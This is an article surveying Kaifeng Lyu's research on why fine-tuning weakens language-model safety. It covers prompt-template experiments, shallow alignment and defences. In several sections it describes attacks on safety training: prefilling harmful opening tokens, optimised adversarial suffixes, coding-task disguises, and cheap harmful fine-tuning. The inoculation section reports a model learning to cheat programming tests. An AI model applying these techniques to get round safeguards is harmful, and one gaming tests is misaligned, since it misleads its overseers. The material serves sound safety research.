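# Kaifeng Lyu's research on fine-tuning safety and training dynamics

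## Kaifeng Lyu's career and the ideas behind his work

Kaifeng Lyu (吕凯风) is a computer scientist who studies how neural networks learn and why the safety training of language models is so easy to undo. He is an assistant professor at the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Companies that release a chatbot usually train it first to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime. Their customers often train the model further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning, and this can weaken the refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Lyu co-wrote two papers on this problem in 2024. Most of his other work is mathematical and concerns the algorithms that train neural networks.

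### From programming contests to a machine learning lab

In 2014 Lyu founded the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese website that automatically runs and scores programs written for informatics olympiads. Strong contestants still host competitions on it, and other sites have reused its code, including a judge for a middle school in Shijiazhuang listed on GitHub's *uoj* topic page.

Lyu studied at Tsinghua in the Yao Class, an undergraduate computer science programme under Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, and received his B.Eng. in 2019. He completed a PhD at Princeton in 2024, advised by the theorist Sanjeev Arora, and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, according to his Tsinghua University faculty page, *Kaifeng Lyu*. Princeton University's notice for his thesis defence, *Kaifeng Lyu FPO* (2024), gives the date as 9 August 2024 and the title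 as "Implicit Bias in Deep Learning Optimization: A Mathematical Examination". Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach certain solutions among the many that fit the data equally well.

At IIIS he heads Tsinghua University's Foundations of Machine Learning Lab (FunML Lab), whose page lists its research directions as theoretical machine learning, AI safety and alignment, and optimisation. In the fall of 2025 he taught a course on building large language models from scratch. His faculty page now lists five doctoral students and one master's student.

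### What he wants from a theory

On his homepage, Lyu writes that a good theory "should come from practice and be able to advance practice". He wants to start with something important that people see when they train real models, explain it mathematically, then use the explanation to decide how to train the next model. His thesis abstract starts from the problem that training a neural network still takes a good deal of guesswork. The call for M3L (2024), a workshop on the mathematics of machine learning that he helped organise, starts from the same problem and adds that trial and error gets very expensive when each trial is a model with billions of parameters.

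This standard is demanding because a correct theorem about a simplified network still fails it if the theorem wouldn't change how anyone trains large models.

Lyu's questions about safety start from the observation that machine learning usually optimises performance in the average case, while safety problems can surface in extreme cases. For example, a chatbot that correctly refuses 9,999 out of 10,000 harmful requests has an excellent average, but an attacker needs only the one it fails to refuse and can try thousands of wordings to find it. Lyu asks what fundamentally causes models to fail in such cases, and which security problems current alignment methods can never fully remove.

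He also asks whether a systematic method, something like cryptography, could one day solve a large class of AI safety problems once and for all. He poses this as an open question and proposes no candidate. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that breaking a code would require solving a mathematical problem that everyone believes to be hard, and such a proof covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet. One obstacle to doing the same for AI safety is that cryptographers can define a successful attack exactly, while whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. Both of his 2024 safety papers use another language model to make that judgement.

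### How a language model learns to answer and to refuse

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, where each probability depends on the tokens before it.

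Training needs a number that measures how badly the model is doing, the loss. For language models this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At 0.5 it falls to 0.69, and at 1 it would be zero. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. At each step the computer works out how a small change in every parameter would affect the loss, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it:

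new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and one pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch.

Developers first apply this recipe to an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been specifically trained to follow or decline instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to reproduce good answers to sample requests, including refusals of harmful ones. Developers then usually train the model on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model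 directly on the comparisons, without the second model. These stages produce an aligned model.

A customer who fine-tunes the aligned model goes back to the simple loss. For a dataset of user messages and desired answers, the computer looks for parameters that minimise

Σ −log p(answer | instructions, user message)

where the sum runs over the customer's examples. If those examples are school maths problems, every term concerns a maths answer. No term penalises the model for losing its refusals, so whether they survive depends on side effects of learning the maths.

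### How researchers measure the damage

The company that runs a model usually inserts the user's message into a prompt template, which consists of fixed text and control symbols. The template for Meta's Llama 2-Chat, for instance, puts one marker before the message and another after it. A template may also contain a safety prompt, an instruction to answer safely. Meta's recommended safety prompt begins by describing the model as "a helpful, respectful and honest assistant".

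The usual score for safety is the attack success rate (ASR). Researchers send the model a fixed set H of harmful requests and have a judge read the answers. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, write the definition as

ASR = (1/|H|) × (number of requests in H whose answer the judge rates unsafe)

so a model that gives harmful answers to 33 of 330 requests has an ASR of 10%, and lower is safer. The figure depends on the requests, on the judge and on where the judge draws the line. Both of Lyu's safety papers use GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as the judge. The one on prompt templates has it score answers from 1 to 5 and counts only the fives.

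An attack success rate shows that a model has become less safe but gives no hint of where in its answers the change took place. For that, researchers compare the probabilities that two models assign to the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

with the sum over all possible outcomes x. Suppose only two first tokens were possible, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure". An aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and its base model gives 0.5 to each. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.37. Had the aligned model given 0.55 and 0.45 instead, the figure would be only 0.005, and for identical distributions it is zero. The order matters too: swapping P and Q in the first case gives 0.51, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary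 sense.

### Harmless data, fewer refusals

Both of Lyu's safety papers build on an experiment he was not involved in. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5.

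Some of the training data were deliberately harmful. Fine-tuning on ten examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, which cost under $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. This is alarming but perhaps not very puzzling, since the examples taught the model to do exactly what the test measured.

More surprisingly, one epoch of fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened the refusals. This happened with each of three datasets: Alpaca and Dolly, which are general collections of instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which consists of instructions about images.

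| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama's fully harmful answers rose from one to 53 on a test of 330 requests. The comparison is fair because the team kept the instructions in the prompt the same before and after fine-tuning and followed Meta's official settings for Llama. Counting only the answers that scored 5 also loses little information. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score after Alpaca was 2.47, and the answers that did not get a 5 averaged about 1.3, so most answers were either thoroughly harmful or close to harmless.

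Qi and his co-authors suggested two explanations: the model might forget its earlier training as it learns something new, or helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict, so that training for the first erodes the second. They also found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, while extra epochs did not necessarily do so. Mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data helped GPT-3.5 Turbo only partly. With 250, 500 and 1,000 such examples, the harmfulness rate was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, still around four times the original rate.

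Later studies have confirmed the effect but differ on its size. Guo and colleagues report that training on only 100 harmless examples raised attack success rates from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, call the damage from ordinary harmless data "comparatively modest" in the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models they tested. Part of the gap may come from the starting models. Wang and colleagues used chat models as released, whereas much of Guo and colleagues' analysis concerns a model aligned on a research dataset, and that model's refusals may have been easier to undo.

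Wang and colleagues also note that content moderation flags some examples in supposedly harmless datasets, so a few bad examples might explain the damage. School maths is a cleaner test. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, still weakened safety substantially in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. Guo and colleagues' result also suggests that bad examples aren't the whole explanation, since randomly chosen examples weakened safety about as much as those that conflicted most with safety training. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same effect in models that take sound as input.

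The basic finding looks solid for small open models. But Wang and colleagues' models and the two in the GSM8K test have between two and eight billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the far larger systems that companies sell in 2026. The cause is less settled. Guo and colleagues list several proposed explanations, including conflict between the new examples and the safety training, aggressive training settings, and the geometry of the loss, and then argue for their own geometric account.

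### Who did what in the two safety papers

The better known of the two papers is mainly the work of other people. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training changes a model's behaviour mostly over the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment and argue that it helps explain why fine-tuning undoes safety training so quickly. Xiangyu Qi, who also led the 2023 experiments, is listed first among the paper's eight authors, and Lyu is third. The last two, Prateek Mittal and Peter Henderson, also worked with Qi on the earlier study. O'Regan (2025), in the Princeton news article *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, describes Mittal and Henderson as the co-principal investigators.

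This paper won one of three Outstanding Paper Awards in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences. The committee started from 36 papers that area chairs had recommended or reviewers had scored exceptionally high, and it also gave three honourable mentions (ICLR, 2025). Lyu's faculty page at Tsinghua lists the prize as a "Best Paper Award", which is not the conference's name for it.

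Lyu had a larger share in the other paper. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists Lyu, Haoyu Zhao and Xinran Gu as equal contributors, followed by three other authors, the last of whom is Arora. According to the bibliography dblp, it appeared at NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences. In the earlier experiments, Qi and his co-authors, like others after them, had fine-tuned and tested each model with the same prompt template, which had seemed like good practice. Lyu and his co-authors asked what would happen with different templates for fine-tuning and testing. They developed a method they called Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, which leaves the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and adds it when the model is in use.

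## Experiments on prompt templates and safety after fine-tuning

In their experiments, Lyu and colleagues assumed that a well-meaning developer fine-tunes an aligned model on useful data, puts it online and controls the prompt template around every user's message. An attacker can type any request but cannot see the model's parameters or change the template. The team separately varied the templates used during and after fine-tuning while keeping the data the same.

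They also wanted to use fine-tuning that a developer would realistically do. Qi and his co-authors had included the Alpaca dataset in their earlier experiments, but fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat on it cut the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 82.92% to about 26%. A sensible developer would not use the resulting model. The team therefore chose datasets that improved the models: GSM8K (school maths problems), ChatDoctor (patients' conversations with doctors) and OpenOrca (general questions with worked reasoning).

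### Three sets of harmful requests

The team first measured safety with AdvBench, an existing set of 520 blunt harmful instructions. Some fine-tuned models did well on it but still failed badly on other requests, so the team wrote DirectHarm4, a set of 400 equally blunt requests, 100 each about malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. They chose these four from about ten categories because these drew harmful answers most easily. DirectHarm4 is therefore good at detecting damage, but a model's attack success rate on it is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave with ordinary users.

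Their other new set, GSM-Danger, contains 100 questions that begin like school maths problems and end with a request for a social media post promoting something dangerous. In one, Billy works out how much beer to buy for a party and then wants a post that turns the party into a drunk-driving competition.

### How the safety prompt stopped working

In the main experiment, the team trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K for six epochs, with three runs for each template. The table gives the averages for the plain chat template, with and without Meta's safety prompt.

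| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in use | Maths accuracy | ASR on DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | No | 20.32% | 2.75% |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 6.52% | 0.00% |
| No | No | 33.39% | 11.00% |
| No | Yes | 30.00% | 1.08% |
| Yes | No | 31.59% | 6.83% |
| Yes | Yes | 33.51% | 18.08% |

Keeping the safety prompt in place throughout, as a cautious developer probably would, gave the worst result in the table, an ASR of 18.08%. Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST), which adds the prompt only after fine-tuning, brought the ASR down to 1.08% but lowered maths accuracy by 3.5 points. The gap in ASR is much too large to be due to chance, since the standard deviations across runs were 2.49 and 0.12 points, respectively.

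This is surprising because models usually do best on inputs like the ones they trained on, so standard practice is to make training resemble use as closely as possible. Lyu and his co-authors reasoned that the same effect could also make a model less safe. If a model learns to comply from harmless examples, that tendency should also be strongest under the template it trained with.

The last two rows fit this idea well. They describe the same fine-tuned models, and removing the safety prompt made them *safer*. During fine-tuning, the models had seen the prompt only with maths problems and helpful answers, never with a refusal, so it may have become a signal to comply. Leaving the prompt out of fine-tuning prevents this. The maths skill carried over to the new template much better than the compliance did.

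Using different templates for training and testing isn't enough to keep a model safe, though. Models trained with the plain chat template gave harmful answers to 20.50% of DirectHarm4 when tested with Alpaca's template, which only asks for a response that completes the request, compared with 11.00% when the templates matched. Training with one safety prompt and testing with another also worked less well than PTST. When models were tested with Self-Reminder, which puts safety instructions both before and after the user's message, the ASR was 6.92% for those trained with Meta's safety prompt and 0.17% for those trained with none.

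PTST has a precedent in Meta's training of Llama 2-Chat. At one stage, Meta generated safe answers with a safety prompt and then trained the model on those answers without it. Meta later dropped the safety prompt from its default code because it made the model less helpful. This is consistent with the table, where the prompt cut the original model's maths accuracy from 20.32% to 6.52%.

### Other models, other data and other remedies

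The pattern held in each of the team's other tests, but not equally strongly. These are the ASRs on DirectHarm4 with a safety prompt in use:

| Model and fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | Safety prompt in fine-tuning and use | Safety prompt in use only (PTST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.75% | 27.00% | 4.50% |
| Llama 2-Chat, OpenOrca | 0.75% | 21.50% | 2.50% |
| Llama 2-Chat, ChatDoctor | 1.05% | 3.75% | 1.50% |
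| Mistral 7B Instruct, GSM8K | 4.50% | 48.00% | 19.00% |

On OpenOrca, PTST also produced the more capable model, which scored 66.04% on a set of easy science questions, against 52.95% for the model that had the safety prompt throughout. On ChatDoctor, there was little damage to prevent. The Mistral results are the least reassuring. The paper describes them as consistent with the others, and the direction is the same, but an ASR of 19% is more than four times the original rate, so it would be hard to say that the model's safety was preserved.

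Lyu and his co-authors tested whether stopping fine-tuning early would give the same benefit. They evaluated Llama after each epoch count from one to six. Without PTST, accuracy and ASR generally rose together, so stopping early left the model safer but less accurate at maths. With PTST, the ASR stayed low throughout. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when they trained it on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 problems from a larger maths dataset.

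Another remedy is to mix refusals into the training data. The team added 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers to the GSM8K training set. With the safety prompt present during both fine-tuning and use, this cut the ASR on DirectHarm4 from 15.75% to 2.50%. However, most of the added requests were single blunt sentences, much like those in the test. On GSM-Danger, where the harmful request is combined with a maths problem, the ASR fell from 38% to 12%. PTST reduced it to 5% without the added refusals and 4% with them. I would not rely on the difference between 12% and 4%, because it amounts to only eight answers in a single run and GSM-Danger tests only one kind of request, but the drop from 38% to 5% is harder to dismiss.

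### Limits of the evidence

Lyu and his co-authors repeated the fine-tuning only for Llama on GSM8K, because of the cost. The results from single runs deserve some suspicion, since Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that safety scores varied surprisingly after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. The large gaps for GPT-3.5 Turbo and OpenOrca would probably appear again if the fine-tuning were repeated, but the two-point gap for ChatDoctor might not. All three models also date from 2023.

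PTST only partly protected Llama against optimised attacks. The team tested 100 harmful requests, each followed by a string of text found by automated search to make the original Llama 2-Chat comply. With the safety prompt, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time on the original model and 15% after fine-tuning with PTST. An attacker who could optimise the strings against the fine-tuned model might succeed more often.

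The method also depends on the developer controlling the template, and developers lose that control once people can download the model. For this reason, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They trained a small reasoning model with a safety prompt and tested it without one, and it became safer. This doesn't contradict PTST, because their training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests, whereas a maths dataset contains no harmful requests.

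Lyu and his co-authors write that their understanding of PTST "remains quite limited". They suggest that models can combine a skill learned under one template with a safety instruction from another, but they don't know what makes this possible.

### Chat formats in newer models

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in newer models in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the token probabilities of a larger "teacher". They trained students from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset, either in each model's usual chat format or as plain text without chat markers. They then tested every student in the chat format. Because the study did not test a safety prompt, it is evidence about mismatched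 formats and not about PTST itself.

Plain-text training damaged safety less than chat-format training. On the SORRY-Bench test, Gemma's attack success rate rose from 16.04% to 19.18% after plain-text distillation and to 51.36% after chat distillation. On HarmBench, Qwen's rate hardly changed with plain text (17.69% to 17.81%) but reached 30.81% with the chat format. Llama's rose from 12.18% to 29.81% with plain text and to 39.75% with the chat format.

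However, the plain-text students also learned much less. Gemma's usefulness score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 22.35 to 23.63 with plain text and to 30.18 with chat. Plain-text training may therefore have preserved safety largely because it barely changed how the model behaves in a chat. Budathoki and her co-authors reject this explanation because one Llama student was both less useful and less safe after plain-text distillation than after ordinary fine-tuning in the chat format. But that comparison changes the training method as well as the format, so it doesn't rule the explanation out. Lyu's maths experiment is more convincing on this point, since PTST kept most of the gain.

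The pattern reversed when the team fine-tuned Gemma in the ordinary way, without a teacher. Its ASR on HarmBench was 20.37% after plain-text training and 13.25% after chat training. They also tested the distilled students in the plain-text format. If a mismatch between training and test formats were all that mattered, the students trained on chats should have been safer in this test. They were clearly safer in only two of six comparisons, which suggests that training in the chat format itself does some damage to safety.

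The team also measured how much distillation changed a direction in the student models' internal activity that earlier researchers had linked to refusal. They computed this direction as the average difference between a model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts. On a scale where 1 means the same direction as before training, Gemma scored 0.99 after plain-text distillation and 0.53 after chat distillation. Qwen's scores were almost identical, and Llama's were 0.97 and 0.75.

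### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting also changes the prompt between training and use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on data that show undesirable behaviour. They added an explicit request for that behaviour to each training prompt and removed the request when testing the model.

For example, they trained a Qwen 2 model on programming solutions that cheat by returning the one value a visible test expects. With ordinary training prompts, the model learned to cheat. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only the given test, the model cheated less afterwards and solved more problems correctly. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the cheating, so training does less to make the model cheat unprompted.

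Wichers and colleagues tested PTST directly as a rival method, by training on the same data with no added instruction and adding a warning against the bad behaviour in use. They report that inoculation consistently did better:

- **Cheating on programming tests:** every inoculation prompt they tried on the Qwen 2 model beat PTST.
- **A false pattern in restaurant reviews:** PTST made little difference, and even the worst inoculation prompt in their main comparison did substantially better.
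- **Agreeing with users' wrong maths answers:** the best of seven PTST warnings reduced this only slightly.
- **Toxic replies on Reddit:** four of five inoculation prompts produced less harassment than PTST.

This result does count against PTST, but on a different problem from Lyu's. Wichers and his co-authors used data that demonstrate the behaviour they wanted to avoid, whereas Lyu's developer has harmless data and wants to keep the model's existing refusals. They also put the warning in the user's message, while Lyu's team put Meta's safety prompt in a separate system message. A developer with clean maths data can therefore learn little from this result about whether to use PTST, though one with flawed data should probably not rely on it.

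The experiments also help to explain the template effect. Unrelated training instructions, such as one not to write code in C#, worked much worse than inoculation, so here too changing the prompt was not enough, and the content of the instruction mattered. Small changes in wording can also weaken inoculation. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In two of the six models tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when someone asked it to.

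### Two theories of how safety erodes

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a formula for how one small training step changes the probability that a model answers acceptably. In the simplest case the answer is a single token and learning about one token has no direct effect on the scores of others. Let A be the probability of an acceptable answer and U = 1 − A. Let a be the distribution of tokens among acceptable answers, u the distribution among unacceptable ones, and p the distribution in the training data. With learning rate η, the change in A is approximately

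η × A × U × [(a − u)·p − A Σaᵢ² + U Σuᵢ²]

The term with p is the data's pull towards acceptable or unacceptable answers. The rest is called the rebound force, and it doesn't depend on the data. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, always with the same token, while its unacceptable answers are spread evenly over four tokens. If the training data contain none of these tokens, the bracket is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.875, so refusals become less likely. If the refusals were also spread evenly over four tokens, the bracket would be only −0.2. Refusals that always use the same token should therefore weaken faster than varied ones.

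Huang and his co-authors tested the theory by teaching models to refuse in styles ranging from one fixed template to a wide variety. Further training on harmless data weakened the narrower refusals faster. They say only that this is consistent with the theory, because they can't measure the forces directly in a large model.

The full formula contains a kernel, a table of numbers that describes how strongly a training step on one prompt affects the answer to another. Prompts with the same template might well affect each other more strongly, which would explain why harmless training does the most damage under the template it used. However, the paper neither derives nor tests this effect. A weaker link between templates should also limit how much of the maths skill carries over, so explaining why PTST lost so little of it would take further work.

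Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, started from a different puzzle. If safety depends on only a few directions among billions of parameters, training on maths should almost always miss them. They prove that it can drift into them anyway, under three conditions. Safety must be very sensitive to a few directions, the first training steps must nearly avoid those directions, and the curvature of the maths loss must bend the path towards them. Early in training, and leaving out smaller terms, the drift after time t is then at least

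(γ/2)t² − εt

where γ measures the bending and ε the small initial overlap. The loss of safety grows with the square of the drift. If ε is negligible, it therefore grows at least with the fourth power of t, so training twice as long multiplies this minimum by 16.

It is less clear whether real fine-tuning meets the proof's conditions. In two small models, the team confirmed that safety is concentrated in few directions. They did not measure the bending, which they say would take too much computation. A simpler score, based on how far fine-tuning had moved the model in the sensitive directions, mostly separated dangerous datasets from benign ones when they trained all the parameters. It did not clearly separate them with LoRA, a very common method that uses fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters.

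Springer and his co-authors do not account for prompt templates, and parameter changes alone cannot explain their effect. Lyu's models fine-tuned with the safety prompt had an attack success rate of 18.08% with the prompt and 6.83% without it, on the same parameters. This result is more compatible with the account of Guo and colleagues, who argue that harmless fine-tuning preserves a model's internal representation of safety but disrupts the later steps that turn it into a refusal. A safety prompt that was not used in fine-tuning might still trigger refusals through a mechanism that fine-tuning left intact. The shift that Budathoki's team measured in the refusal direction seems to conflict with this account, although eight epochs of distillation may change a model more than the brief fine-tuning that Guo's team considered. Measuring that direction in one of Lyu's models, with and without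 the safety prompt, would be a useful next test.

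## Measurements of how deep safety training reaches into an answer

The template experiments scored whole answers, whereas Qi and colleagues, including Lyu, compared models token by token in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer opens. If so, anything that gets a model past its usual opening should also avoid most of the effects of that training.

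### Where aligned and base models differ

Aligned models usually begin their refusals with the same few words. On the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 fine-tuning study, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the aligned Gemma-7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To test how much these openings matter, the team wrote the first words of each answer for the base models and let them continue. The table gives the share of answers that were harmful.

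| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model that starts an answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" will probably continue refusing, because people who write those words rarely go on to help, and the model learned that pattern from its pretraining text. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings likely.

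The existence of a shortcut doesn't prove that real safety training takes it. To test that, the team paired each instruction x with a harmful answer y, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safeguards. At each position k they computed the KL divergence

D(aligned(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁))

which measures how differently the two models would continue a harmful answer that has already reached that point. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

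Suppose safety training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 in the base model to 0.001, but changes nothing else. The whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, yet anyone who can supply the first token gets the base model's behaviour back. Llama 2-Chat behaved somewhat like this. It went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when its answer already began with five harmful tokens, and 57.0% of the time when it began with forty.

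Qi and colleagues think that ordinary training rewards the shortcut because it doesn't account for how far into an answer the safety training reaches. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies answers written by people, and people don't naturally write an answer that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In RLHF, the model earns rewards for answers it writes itself. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, training almost never penalizes what it would write after a harmful opening.

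### What the first steps of fine-tuning change

The same measurements help explain why fine-tuning undoes refusals so quickly. The team trained Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, in batches of 64. The model's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss was highest on the first few tokens, where the model gave a refusal high probability, so the gradients were largest there. The fine-tuned model also differed most from the original at those positions.

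Harmless data produced a similar pattern of gradients. Aligned models have learned to open ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many task datasets go straight to the answer. The model therefore gives the first token a low probability, and the resulting large update may also change how it begins refusals. Attack success rates rose little after the first ten steps, which is consistent with this explanation. When the team trained Llama on Samsum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, the rate was 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% after more than 600. On a set of database queries, the figures were 13.6% and 14.9%.

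### Training a model to recover

If safety training is too shallow, one remedy is to show the model what to do after a bad start. Qi and colleagues collected 256 triplets, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They then trained Llama 2-Chat to minimise

α × E[−log p(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + (1 − α) × E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

where E denotes an average over the training data. The first term teaches the model to refuse after k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term covers harmless requests x′, with the original model's own answers y′, and is there to keep the model useful. The team set α to 0.2.

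| Attack | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer begun with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many samples with varied settings, worst one counted | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Request disguised as a coding task | 82.5% | 53.5% |

The model's general performance fell only slightly. Its win rate on AlpacaEval dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on five other tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming changed by at most 1.3 points. The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens. However, the conference version adds a caveat to the 2024 preprint that KL divergence shows only that two models differ, not which one is safer. The attack results are therefore better evidence of the model's safety.

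Those results are much stronger for the attack that resembles the training data. The coding attack still worked more than half the time, perhaps because it relies on the model not recognising the request as harmful. Mittal, one of the paper's senior authors, told O'Regan that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient.

The protection also depends on how many harmful tokens the training examples contain. When the team used at most five, the attack success rate was 3.0% for answers that began with five harmful tokens and 41.8% for those that began with forty. When they used up to 100, the rate was only 6.7% for answers that began with 160. The protection therefore extended to longer harmful openings than those used in training, but five tokens were too few to protect well against openings of forty.

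Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples still broke the deeper model's safety, raising its attack success rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model. Its durability against fine-tuning is described as "better" in the preprint and "slightly better" in the conference version. That wording seems too modest for harmless data, since the deeper model's attack success rate after training on Samsum was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original.

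### Protecting the first five tokens

The second remedy changes the fine-tuning itself. If most of the damage happens in the first few tokens, holding those tokens in place should prevent it. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual loss on a training answer y with

Σₜ −(2/βₜ) × log σ(βₜ × log[p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / p_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)])

where p is the model in training, p_aligned is the original and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The number βₜ sets how tightly the loss holds position t. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight

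wₜ = 2σ(βₜΔₜ), with Δₜ = log p_aligned − log p

The models are identical at the start, so Δₜ is zero and the weight is 1. If training then raises a token's log-probability by 1, making it about 2.7 times as likely, Δₜ is −1 and the weight is about 0.24 if β is 2 but 0.95 if β is 0.1. The higher β therefore removes most of the pressure to make the token still more likely, while the lower β leaves training almost unchanged. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

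On the harmful examples, this reduced the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 88.9% to 4.6% for Llama and from 81.6% to 1.9% for Gemma. The choice of positions mattered, since a β of 0.1 everywhere left Llama's rate at 86.2%, while a β of 2 everywhere kept it at 0.5% but left the model with only 2.1% accuracy on GSM8K maths problems. Even with the chosen settings, Llama's GSM8K accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, though Gemma's did not fall.

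This is probably the paper's best evidence that the opening tokens matter causally, since constraining five of them stopped most of the damage. But the constraint does little to protect later tokens, so a model trained on harmful data under it may still be easy to exploit once someone else writes the opening. It also helps only when the company offering the fine-tuning controls the loss.

For harmless data, a much simpler change did nearly as well. The team had combined the new loss with a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. They also tested each part separately on Llama:

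| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | New loss | New loss, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

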